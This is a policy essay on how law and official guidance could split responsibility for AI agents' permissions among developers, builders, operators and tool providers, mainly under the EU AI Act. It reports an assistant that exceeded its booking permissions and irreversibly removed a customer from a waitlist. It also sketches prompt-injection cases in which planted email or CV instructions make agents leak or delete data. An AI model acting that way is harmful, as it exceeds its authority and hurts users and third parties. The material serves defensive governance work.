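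Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that no California law yet sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The state has created a scheme of accredited auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, have them audited every year and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. Moses expects some version of the shutdown provision to pass and the federal government to resist binding requirements.

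Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would rely on liability instead. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly capable but narrow, while a chatbot may know about almost everything but take no action without a person. He thinks a system strong in all three could replace human decision-makers and escape their control.

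An appendix to Keep the Future Human proposes treating the creation and operation of such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that US courts have applied to work such as blasting with explosives. Liability would be strict. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

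Systems that lacked one of the three properties could qualify for a safe harbour, where ordinary fault-based liability would apply. The safe harbour would cover AI that is weak, narrow or passive, as well as AI with a strong guarantee of safety. To claim it, a developer would normally submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the conditions, to a public agency or an accredited auditor for approval.

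Unlike SB 53, strict liability would give developers a financial reason to care about permissions. A company could avoid this liability by selling an agent that does only one job, or one that cannot take a series of actions without a person involved. But a model's autonomy depends partly on what others connect it to. A customer might take a model sold as passive and run it in a loop with access to a payment function. Aguirre anticipates this by asking whether a system would remain passive even after modest modification. Most current general-purpose models would fail that test, because connecting them to tools takes little work.

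The website's summary of Keep the Future Human describes strict liability for developers, but the appendix covers operation as well as creation, so a company that ran such an agent could also be liable for a victim's entire loss. The proposal is still harsher on developers than current law.

Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, in Keep the Future Human, presents liability and legal caps on computing power as parts of a wider plan to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence. Someone who wants capable general agents with proper limits may think strict liability is too blunt, since a developer would pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Reducing a developer's liability when it accepts limits on autonomy does not depend on Aguirre's wider plan.

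### From driver to company

The UK has already moved responsibility from a user to a company because a machine took over the user's work. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in specified circumstances, such as on motorways. A company called the authorised self-driving entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding that arise from the way the car drives.

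Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a person who has to supervise lane-keeping software is still the driver. When a self-driving system needs to hand back control, it issues a "transition demand", and the user has a set period in which to take over. The user's immunity ends when that period does. The user remains responsible for matters other than driving, including insurance and seat belts for children.

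A similar rule for agents would depend on whether anyone was reviewing the work. A programmer who approves each command is like the supervising driver. If the same programmer leaves an agent to work overnight, nobody is monitoring it, and the programmer can fairly argue that the company that sold it for unsupervised work should answer for its behavior. An agent that paused for approval would be making a transition demand, and would have to allow enough time for someone to read what it proposed.

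The comparison supports the principle that responsibility should follow control, but it does not clearly support holding the model developer responsible. The authorised entity is the company that presents the whole vehicle for approval and takes responsibility for it, even if another company trained the software that recognises pedestrians. Its counterpart for an AI agent is usually the agent builder, unless the model developer sells the finished agent itself.

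The Act also works because a regulator approves each vehicle for particular conditions and can judge it against the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A general-purpose agent has no similarly defined operating conditions, and nobody has agreed what a careful and competent agent would do with an administrator's password. When a vehicle has no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journey, so the manufacturer is not the only responsible party even when the vehicle is fully autonomous.

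### Customers the developer does not know

The most important objection to holding developers responsible is that they rarely know what a customer's agent is for. If the law made developers answer for every excessive permission, they would have to either investigate each customer or remove functions that many customers legitimately need.

Even without this knowledge, a developer can do a good deal by setting defaults. It could train the model to ask before any action that is hard to reverse, and let customers turn this off for particular functions. Its sample code and software kits could start with read-only functions and require builders to make a deliberate choice to add one that can run any command. These defaults would take a few minutes to change for a customer with a good reason to delete records, and would give the safer setting to customers who never thought about the question.

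The developer can also attach conditions to its service. Google does not know the purpose of every app that connects to Gmail, yet it requires extra verification for apps that request access to read mail. A model developer could sell ordinary access to anyone, and ask customers who want long unsupervised runs to show that they use narrow credentials and keep logs. The EU code's examples of safety measures already include vetted access and tools that help other companies reduce risk, so a regulator would not have to invent these methods.

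These measures have limits too. A developer can see that a customer has described a function to the model as "read mail", but not whether the token behind it also allows sending. For that, it would have to rely on the customer's word or an audit. Defaults also lose their value if builders routinely switch them off, and conditions of service do not bind someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

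A developer that imposes strict conditions on access on its own may lose business to a rival that imposes none, which is a reason for the law to set minimum conditions for every large developer. The developer would then answer only for the defaults it ships, the tendencies it trains and the conditions on which it sells access, rather than for an agent's permissions as a whole. It can control all three without knowing what the customer's agent is for.

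## The case for dividing the duty by control and knowledge

Model developers rarely know what their customers' agents are for, and operators rarely know how a model behaves under attack. People who would divide the duty conclude that each party should answer only for the risks it understands and can control.

The principle behind this position comes from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor. Reed and colleagues cite it in their July 2026 paper and describe it as a condition for coherent accountability: the responsible party must know of a risk and be able to control it at the same time. An employee who notices that the email assistant uses an administrator's account, but has no authority to change it, does not meet this condition. Neither does a shop that could revoke the assistant's token today but has not heard that the latest update made the model easier to deceive. Penalising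 either would be unfair and would probably not prevent the next leak.

Reed and colleagues claim that no party has both control and knowledge of a whole agent. Model developers know their models' limitations and common failures, but not how customers will use them. Agent builders are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers, but they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Operators best understand how they will use the agent and what would happen if it failed, but they may not know about weaknesses that others have already found. A customer whose letter leaks from the firm's mailbox had no say in how the agent was built or used.

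Dividing the duty by control and knowledge works only if a regulator applies the principle to one risk at a time. Taken literally, it would excuse everyone. The builder knows which functions the assistant has and can remove one, while the operator knows which account it connected and can disconnect it. Neither needs to understand the whole agent to do this.

The principle also gives companies a reason not to find things out. Reed and colleagues describe this incentive among regulated firms, where a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues that a related defence in US negligence law misallocates responsibility. In that defence, a developer says it could not have foreseen a harm because the exact chain of events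 was new or obscure. A fairer test would treat a party as knowing whatever it could have learned with reasonable effort. For permissions, this test would demand little, because a company can apply least privilege without predicting any particular attack.

### Risks that the operator inherits

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an operator may not know about risks that its suppliers built into an agent, and each needs a different remedy.

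Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, usually for commercial reasons. A developer might discover that its model is easier to deceive when a malicious instruction comes at the end of a long email thread, and tell nobody outside the company. An operator could in theory demand such information in its contract, but it would have to know what to ask for, and Reed and colleagues expect confidentiality to limit what it gets. Suppliers should therefore have a duty to disclose such information.

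The developer may not know about the risk either, perhaps because nobody there has tried the agent on a long thread. A duty to disclose would not help in that case, but a duty to test might, and it should fall on a company with the staff and access to test.

Other risks exist only once someone combines the parts. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) with two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The models produced vulnerable software in fewer than 3% of cases separately and in 43% together, although neither violated its own safety specifications. The experiment shows that tests of each part can miss what the combination will do, but it does not measure how often agents fail this way by accident, because it studied deliberate misuse and both models are now old. Only the party that combines the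 parts, usually the builder or the operator, can test the result.

Nugteren, a fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila, would divide responsibility "according to visibility". Model developers would document what they know about how their models interact with other systems, and state plainly where they have not tested this. Agent builders and operators, who see the real setting, would be mainly responsible for testing in it.

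Microsoft, which sells both models and agents, funded the research by Reed and colleagues and employs Nugteren. The company benefits if its customers remain primarily responsible. However, both papers propose new duties for suppliers, which would burden Microsoft.

### Why the operator stays primarily responsible

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, rather than equally. The regulated organisation that uses the agent would still be primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the AI acts on its behalf, though they concede that it cannot control everything the AI does.

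Data protection authorities have already refused to let organisations blame an automated system. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was the cause. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. If operators could avoid responsibility by blaming their suppliers, they would have little reason to choose suppliers carefully.

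Reed and colleagues conclude that an organisation cannot rely on reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards, and must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do so that it cannot make decisions outside the range the organisation expects.

To address the risks that operators inherit, Reed and colleagues look at two ways UK financial regulation influences suppliers. One is through contracts. When a bank outsources IT, the Financial Conduct Authority requires it to ensure that the supplier discloses any development that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering contract terms written for financial firms.

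Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar terms for agents, because nobody can promise that an agent will never do something unexpected. This is a good objection to guaranteeing behaviour, but a weaker one to guaranteeing permissions. The builder of an email assistant can easily promise not to add a send function without telling the bank first, even though it cannot promise that the model will never obey a malicious email.

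The other way is to regulate suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must submit annual self-assessments and take part in scenario tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues think all the major model developers will become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on their models. They also warn that foreign governments may object, and that a developer could face contradictory rules from many countries. The regime is meant for disruption across the financial system, so a bank's email assistant with too many permissions would be too small a problem for it.

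The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that some small businesses that supply services directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A shop with four employees, for example, has neither a bank's bargaining power nor a financial regulator to insist on better terms. The Institute recommends giving distinct responsibilities to the appropriate party in each supply chain, while taking account of the parties' unequal resources. For small operators, the law would therefore have to impose the duty to disclose on suppliers, because the operators could not negotiate it themselves.

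### What official guidance asks of each party

Two sets of official guidance published in 2026 show how far governments have gone towards such a division. One is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, and which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. One of their examples of overly broad access is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

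The guidance covers four stages in an agent's life, and a note at the start of each names its main audience. The design stage is for developers, the development stage is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation stages are for vendors and operators. "Developer" here means the developer of an agent, which in most cases is the agent builder.

Singapore launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA sets out a chain of model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. It addresses its advice to the deployer and treats the others mostly as companies the deployer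 has to manage.

Model developers get the least advice addressed specifically to them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend training agents in simulated environments and using adversarial tests to catch agents that achieve a goal in unintended ways. Often only the company that trains the model can do this, but the agencies direct the advice to agent developers and vendors in general. IMDA tells deployers to ask their suppliers for disclosures about an agent's capabilities and how it handles data. A deployer could pass that request on to the model developer, but a voluntary framework would not oblige the model developer to answer.

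The agencies are much more specific about what agent builders should do. They say a builder should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, limit its permissions to the minimum needed for approved tasks, and include points where a person can approve or interrupt its work. The builder should also turn on detailed logging by default, restrict the agent to an approved list of tools, and prevent it from changing its own permissions.

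Operators should expand an agent's access in stages as they learn how it behaves. They should issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and check authorisation at every request. The agencies illustrate the last point with a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at startup. After an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the agent still relies on that initial check and calls sensitive account functions. From there, the attacker reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds.

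IMDA also says an operator should issue all its agents' identities from one central system that tracks their permissions, and tie each identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If a supplier cannot offer narrowly scoped keys or logs of the agent's tool calls, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or keeping the agent away from sensitive data. The operator also has to tell its users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what the users are responsible for.

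Tool providers are rarely addressed, although they can stop an action when everyone else has failed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August in which a person asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre responded with a reminder about agents that take unintended shortcuts. But a booking system that checked each request against that customer's permissions would have rejected both changes, whether they came from an agent or a person.

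The Five Eyes agencies tell developers to follow least privilege by limiting permissions when they design an agent, and tell vendors and operators to do the same when they run it. This overlap is sensible security advice, since one limit can still work when the other fails. If it became a legal duty, however, each company could say that it had relied on the other. A law would have to separate the permissions a product requests, which the developer decides, from those an organisation grants, which the operator decides.

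### Dividing the duty for the email assistant

Suppose a firm buys an assistant that only summarises its employees' email, and connects it to Gmail. The table divides the duty between four companies. Its last column shows which parts come from published guidance or proposals and which apply the knowledge-and-control principle to this example.

| Party | Duty | Evidence it would have to keep | Failure for which it alone would answer | Basis |
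|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test how often the model obeys instructions planted in emails, and tell builders the results and what it has not tested | Test results for each version, and dated notices to builders | Releasing an update that it knew was easier to deceive, without telling builders | Application; Nugteren proposes a similar duty for interactions between agents |
| Agent builder | Include only the functions, and request only the scopes, that summarising needs | A list of functions and scopes for each release, with a reason for each | Shipping the assistant with a send function | Duty from the Australian Cyber Security Centre; evidence and failure are application |
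| Operator | Connect only the mailboxes the task needs, and withdraw access that is no longer needed | A register of agents, their permissions and the person responsible for each | Connecting the assistant to an administrator's account | Duty from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and IMDA; register based on IMDA; failure is application |
| Tool provider | Offer a read-only scope, and reject any request outside it | A log of requests, the scope of each token and the decision | Sending an email for an app that has only a read-only token | Application |

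The employees who read the summaries have no row because the firm would answer for its own staff. A private person who installs the assistant at home is the operator, but nobody could reasonably expect them to keep a register. Google's record of what they approved on the consent screen would have to replace it.

"Alone" means that no other company's mistake would excuse the failure. Suppose an attacker's email leads the assistant to forward a confidential contract. An inspector finds a send function on the builder's list for that release and concludes that the builder breached its duty. If the firm had also connected an administrator's account, it breached its own duty too. The inspector could penalise both without deciding which breach contributed more to the leak. A court dividing the client's losses between them would have to decide that, which is one reason to keep advance duties separate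 from liability.

The evidence column matters because each company holds most of the records that would reveal its own failures. If keeping them were optional, careful companies would accumulate more evidence against themselves than careless ones. Mozilla (2025) recognises a similar problem for people who claim compensation after AI causes harm. It proposes that companies along the chain share responsibility where a claimant can show fault, and that claimants have a lighter burden of proof and better access to evidence.

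Some leaks could happen even if all four companies complied. Suppose the firm also runs a scheduling agent, which reads the assistant's summaries and sends meeting invitations. An attacker's instruction ends up in a summary, and the scheduling agent copies the terms of a contract into an invitation addressed to the attacker. The assistant can only read, but the scheduling agent needs permission to send invitations. Only the firm knows that one agent's output feeds the other, and only it could have separated them. The firm should therefore answer for the connection, which is a practical reason to treat the operator as primarily responsible.

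That reasoning fails if the scheduling agent belongs to another company, since neither company can then see both agents. Nugteren proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers and that companies keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened between them. Both measures would help an investigator after a leak, but they would not let either company know in advance that the combination was dangerous, so dividing the duty by control and knowledge still leaves a gap here.

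### When many parties share a duty

The strongest objection to dividing the duty is that if everyone is partly responsible, nobody does the work. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. Singhal (2026) explains in *The Conscience Fallacy* that responsibility becomes hard to locate when many contributors produce one outcome. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility may become too diffuse to be effective. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists dispersed responsibility among the ways that AI supply chains themselves cause harm.

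The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical case within a single organisation, where several agents work together to approve payments and one payment goes wrong. Each agent made only part of the decision, and the logs are scattered, so the organisation cannot work out which component or design choice caused the error.

There is some evidence that it is hard to trace a failure to the agent that caused it. Nugteren cites tests by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which leading AI systems tried to identify which agent had caused a group of agents to fail at a task, and at which step. They picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the same kind of logs, and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. AI has improved considerably since those tests, but better analysis will not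 help much where the logs lack the necessary information.

These results are a strong objection to any scheme that must first determine who caused a failure. The objection is much weaker for duties that apply before a failure, because an inspector can compare an agent's permissions with its task before anything goes wrong.

A law can meet this objection and still divide the work among several companies, as long as each duty has exactly one holder. For example, "The builder shall not request a scope that the product's stated purpose does not need" makes one company responsible, whereas "The parties shall ensure that the agent has appropriate access" would invite the problem of many hands. Singhal makes the compatible proposal that incident reports should cover who decided as well as what the model did. Singhal argues that the people and institutions behind an agent should answer according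 to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

Naming one holder of the duty is hard, even within a single firm. PwC Singapore, the subject of one of IMDA's case studies, uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for using the application responsibly. The technology risk team advises on access rights, the development team configures the tools, and the users review the drafts. The roles are clear, but if an agent turned out to have too much access, the owner, the risk team and the developers could each point to someone else's part in the decision.

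The company Terminal 3 has a stricter arrangement for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that defines which employee records the agent can use, which expense claims qualify and the largest total it can transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits and logs the attempt. If the maximum transfer is too high, it is clear that the director set it. Terminal 3 sells data-privacy technology and supplied this account of its own system, so the example shows that a company can make one person responsible for a permission limit, but not how well the arrangement works in practice.

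Putting the whole duty on one company and letting it recover its costs from the others by contract would be simpler to enforce, and it could work between a bank and a large software supplier. It would work badly for the shop with four employees, which would carry the entire duty and have no realistic way to pass any of it to a model developer on another continent. The likely result is what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", an idea Singhal also discusses, in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure while the system's reputation stays intact.

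A list of duties will also leave something out, so the law needs to make one party responsible by default for any risk the list omits. The operator is the natural choice, since it decided to use the agent and can disconnect it. This would be fair to a small firm only if its suppliers had told it what the agent could do. For example, a builder that never told a shop about an agent's send function should answer for the shop's failure to switch it off.

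## How the EU AI Act divides the duty for an agent

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed attempt to divide these duties by law. It gives separate obligations to the company that trains a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. The Act has no article on an agent's permissions, so any duty to limit them must come from its more general requirements. The strictest of these apply only to systems with certain purposes, and not before December 2027.

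### One agent, two regulated objects

The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models but has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. An agent usually involves both a model and a system, so the rules for both apply to it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent builder uses another company's model, the model comes under Chapter V of the Act, which binds the model developer. If the agent is high-risk, it comes under Chapter III, which binds the agent builder and the operator. A company that trains a model and also sells its own agent has both sets of duties.

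An agent builder can become responsible for a model by retraining it. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, set the threshold at a third of the computing power used in the original training. Connecting a model to a mailbox or a payment system involves no training, so a builder can add any number of tools without crossing that threshold.

Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Some are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

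### What each party owes

Under Article 53, a model developer must give the companies that build on its model enough information to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. For an email assistant, that could include how often the model follows instructions planted in a message. But the Act does not say how detailed the information must be. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt point out that a developer could report good performance on a wide range of tasks and add only general caveats. A company building on the model would have few ways to demand more.

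Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in this class, and the code of practice includes both in the risk assessment.

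The builder of a high-risk agent has the longest list of duties. Article 9 requires it to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the agent's life, but only those it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises this restriction because some harms emerge only when an agent interacts with the world in ways its builder did not foresee. The criticism matters less for excessive permissions, since a builder can remove an unneeded function before selling the agent.

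Article 14 requires the agent to be designed so that a person can monitor, override and stop it. Nannini and colleagues argue that if the builder's risk assessment finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the agent would have to ask for confirmation before taking an irreversible action, such as emailing someone outside the company, because reviewing the action afterwards would not be enough.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closest to a rule of least privilege. It requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use or performance. Nannini and colleagues reason that an agent can meet this requirement only if something other than the model enforces its limits, so an instruction in the prompt would not be enough. The builder would have to expose only the functions the task requires, stop the agent from exceeding the access rights of the person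 using it, and restrict open-ended abilities such as running code.

This is an interpretation, because the article does not mention permissions. A European standard on AI cybersecurity should eventually turn the article into specific requirements, but in early 2026 it was still a working draft. *Regulating AI Agents* is more critical of Article 15, arguing that the Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, to be achieved through backups and fail-safes, and largely leaves out agents that pursue their goals by unintended means. Least privilege would help with those agents too.

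The operator of a high-risk agent has much lighter duties under Article 26 than the builder does. It has to follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, suspend it if a risk appears and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private companies, such as those that use AI to assess creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this light treatment concerning because operators decide on an agent's tools, permissions and environment. Builders have to design oversight measures, but nothing clearly obliges operators to put them into practice.

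A builder could partly make up for this in its instructions. If the instructions limit an agent to a read-only credential for a database, an operator that connects it with an administrator's account breaches Article 26. But the operator's duty is then only as strict as the builder makes it, and a builder competing for customers may prefer to leave such conditions out.

### When an operator becomes a provider

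Under Article 25, an operator or any other company takes on the builder's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of a change of purpose in which a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has not altered the chat system's technology. The paper is part of a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on through a think tank of which they are members.

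The answer is less clear if the company gives the chat system to all its staff, and people in human resources use it to summarise CVs but still rank candidates by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many operators into providers, which would go against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

Agents make the question harder because one with access to a whole organisation's systems might contribute to a hiring decision even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25 badly suited to this case because it assumes that someone made a deliberate choice. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, extend to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to decide whether the high-risk duties apply, but it would not settle who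 owes them when nobody chose the purpose.

An amendment adopted in June 2026 requires a system's original builder to help a company that takes over its role by changing the system's purpose. The builder has to provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. An operator that ignores such a notice takes on all the duties of a provider and has no right under this rule to the original builder's help.

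Suppliers of tools and components have a narrower duty. Article 25(4) requires them and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This can work for a database company that has a contract with the agent's builder. But Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent may find and connect to new tools while running, and its builder cannot have signed a contract in advance with a supplier it didn't know about. They and *Regulating AI Agents* find that the companies behind these tools fall largely outside the Act. A builder can avoid the problem by restricting its agent to an approved list of tools, which the Five Eyes security agencies already recommend.

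### Whether new access is a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

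Adding tools can meet this definition, as in Schnurr's example of a system that gains functions allowing it to use external tools and operate more autonomously. Adding data sources can too. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department later feeds in performance reviews and attendance records so that the system can also assess employees for promotion, and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the system's provider.

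A wider credential for an existing tool is a harder case. Suppose the retailer lets the system change and delete records in the applicant database, which it could previously only read. The system's purpose and tools stay the same. But Schnurr recommends drawing on the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The test there is whether an update enables new attacks or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The wider credential would probably meet this test, because an applicant who hid instructions in a CV might now be able to get other people's records deleted.

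The change would not count as a modification if the original assessment had covered that level of access. Nannini and colleagues likewise see no modification when an agent chooses among tools that its provider has documented and tested. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore decide strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A provider could list every tool and credential a customer might want, but it would have to show that the agent met the requirements with all of them connected. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools can take up to *kⁿ* paths through a task of *n* steps, which is a good reason to keep the list short. With ten tools and six steps, there are up to a million paths.

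A combination of systems can also become riskier without a substantial modification to any of them. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first system's provider recalibrates it as planned, the second may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The same problem arises with the email assistant and the scheduling agent that could together leak a contract.

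Nannini and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act's definition of modification. The Act takes the idea from product-safety law, which is designed around discrete events such as software updates, whereas an agent's behaviour can drift gradually as its memory grows. They conclude that nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its drift is untraceable. Changes to permissions fit the definition more easily because someone issues a credential or connects a tool at a particular moment, so a log can show when the agent's access went beyond what the builder had assessed.

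Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, was still preparing those guidelines. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

### An email assistant and a recruitment agent

The email assistant is probably not high-risk, because managing a person's mail is not one of the purposes in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues list only one set of AI Act provisions for this kind of agent, the transparency rules in Article 50. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system and that generated content carry a machine-readable mark. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the final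 guidelines on these rules include specific wording on agents. The rules matter more for an assistant that writes to other people than for one that only summarises its owner's mail, but they do not limit what either can access.

Suppose a software company sells an agent that screens job applicants. It reads CVs from the employer's database, ranks the candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. Recruitment is in Annex III, so this agent is high-risk. Its builder could claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that only do preparatory work, but that would be hard to justify for an agent that ranks people, and a national authority could overrule the claim.

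The table lists the AI Act duties that concern each agent's permissions, or come closest to doing so. The duties specific to the recruitment agent apply from December 2027.

| Party | Email assistant | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tell builders what the model can and cannot do (Art. 53); reduce systemic risks if the model has them (Art. 55) | Same as for the email assistant |
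| Agent builder | Transparency only (Art. 50) | Assess the risks of the agent's access (Art. 9); build in logging (Art. 12); supply instructions (Art. 13); let a person stop the agent (Art. 14); secure it against manipulation (Art. 15) |
| Operator | No duty to limit access | Follow the instructions, supervise the agent, monitor it and keep logs (Art. 26); take on the builder's duties after making a substantial modification (Art. 25) |
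| Tool provider | No duty | Agree in writing on the information and access the builder needs (Art. 25(4)) |

According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft cybersecurity standard illustrates least privilege with an email agent that needs only read access. But the standard supports Article 15, which applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so the builder of an ordinary email assistant would not have to follow the example.

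### Broad access for an ordinary purpose

Under the Act, an agent that can only read and rank CVs is high-risk, but a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands on a company's servers. Moving an email assistant from one employee's mailbox to an administrator's account makes it much more dangerous but leaves its purpose the same, so its risk category does not change. The rule on substantial modification does not cover this change because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

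The Act classifies systems by their intended use and models largely by the computing power used to train them. An agent can therefore gain new tools and permissions, and become riskier, without anyone acquiring new duties. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this a basic weakness of the Act.

Other EU laws cover some of this gap. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026, which Nannini and colleagues describe. It advises against giving an agent three abilities together without human oversight: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. An email assistant that can send messages by itself has all three, so somebody would have to approve its messages or remove one of the abilities. Under data protection law, this responsibility falls on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which is usually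 the operator.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027 and covers software whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. But it may not cover an agent sold purely as an online service, and it deals with security against attack rather than harm from an agent's normal operation. For ordinary agents that are not part of a physical product, Nannini and colleagues find that no EU law requires anyone to prevent that kind of harm in advance.

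The Commission's draft guidelines would narrow the gap. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. So the provider of an open-ended office agent could not avoid the strictest duties just by adding a disclaimer. But it could avoid them by genuinely excluding hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and still sell an agent able to change or delete most of a company's files.

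The European Commission also says it is monitoring agents and will consider further strategies if necessary. It has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating agents' safety and security.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a risk-based law should leave ordinary products alone, and that a conformity assessment for every email assistant would cost small builders a lot for little benefit. That is a good argument against applying all of Chapter III to ordinary agents, but a much weaker one against requiring only that an agent's functions and credentials match its stated purpose, which a builder could do without a conformity assessment.

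### The timetable and enforcement so far

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In June the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model developers' duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers; most transparency rules |
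| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The European Commission (2026) confirmed the December 2026 date for older systems when it published its transparency guidelines. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires little more of the recruitment agent's builder than of the email assistant's builder, although data protection law already restricts automated decisions about people. The duties under the Act that regulators can enforce now fall mostly on the model developer.

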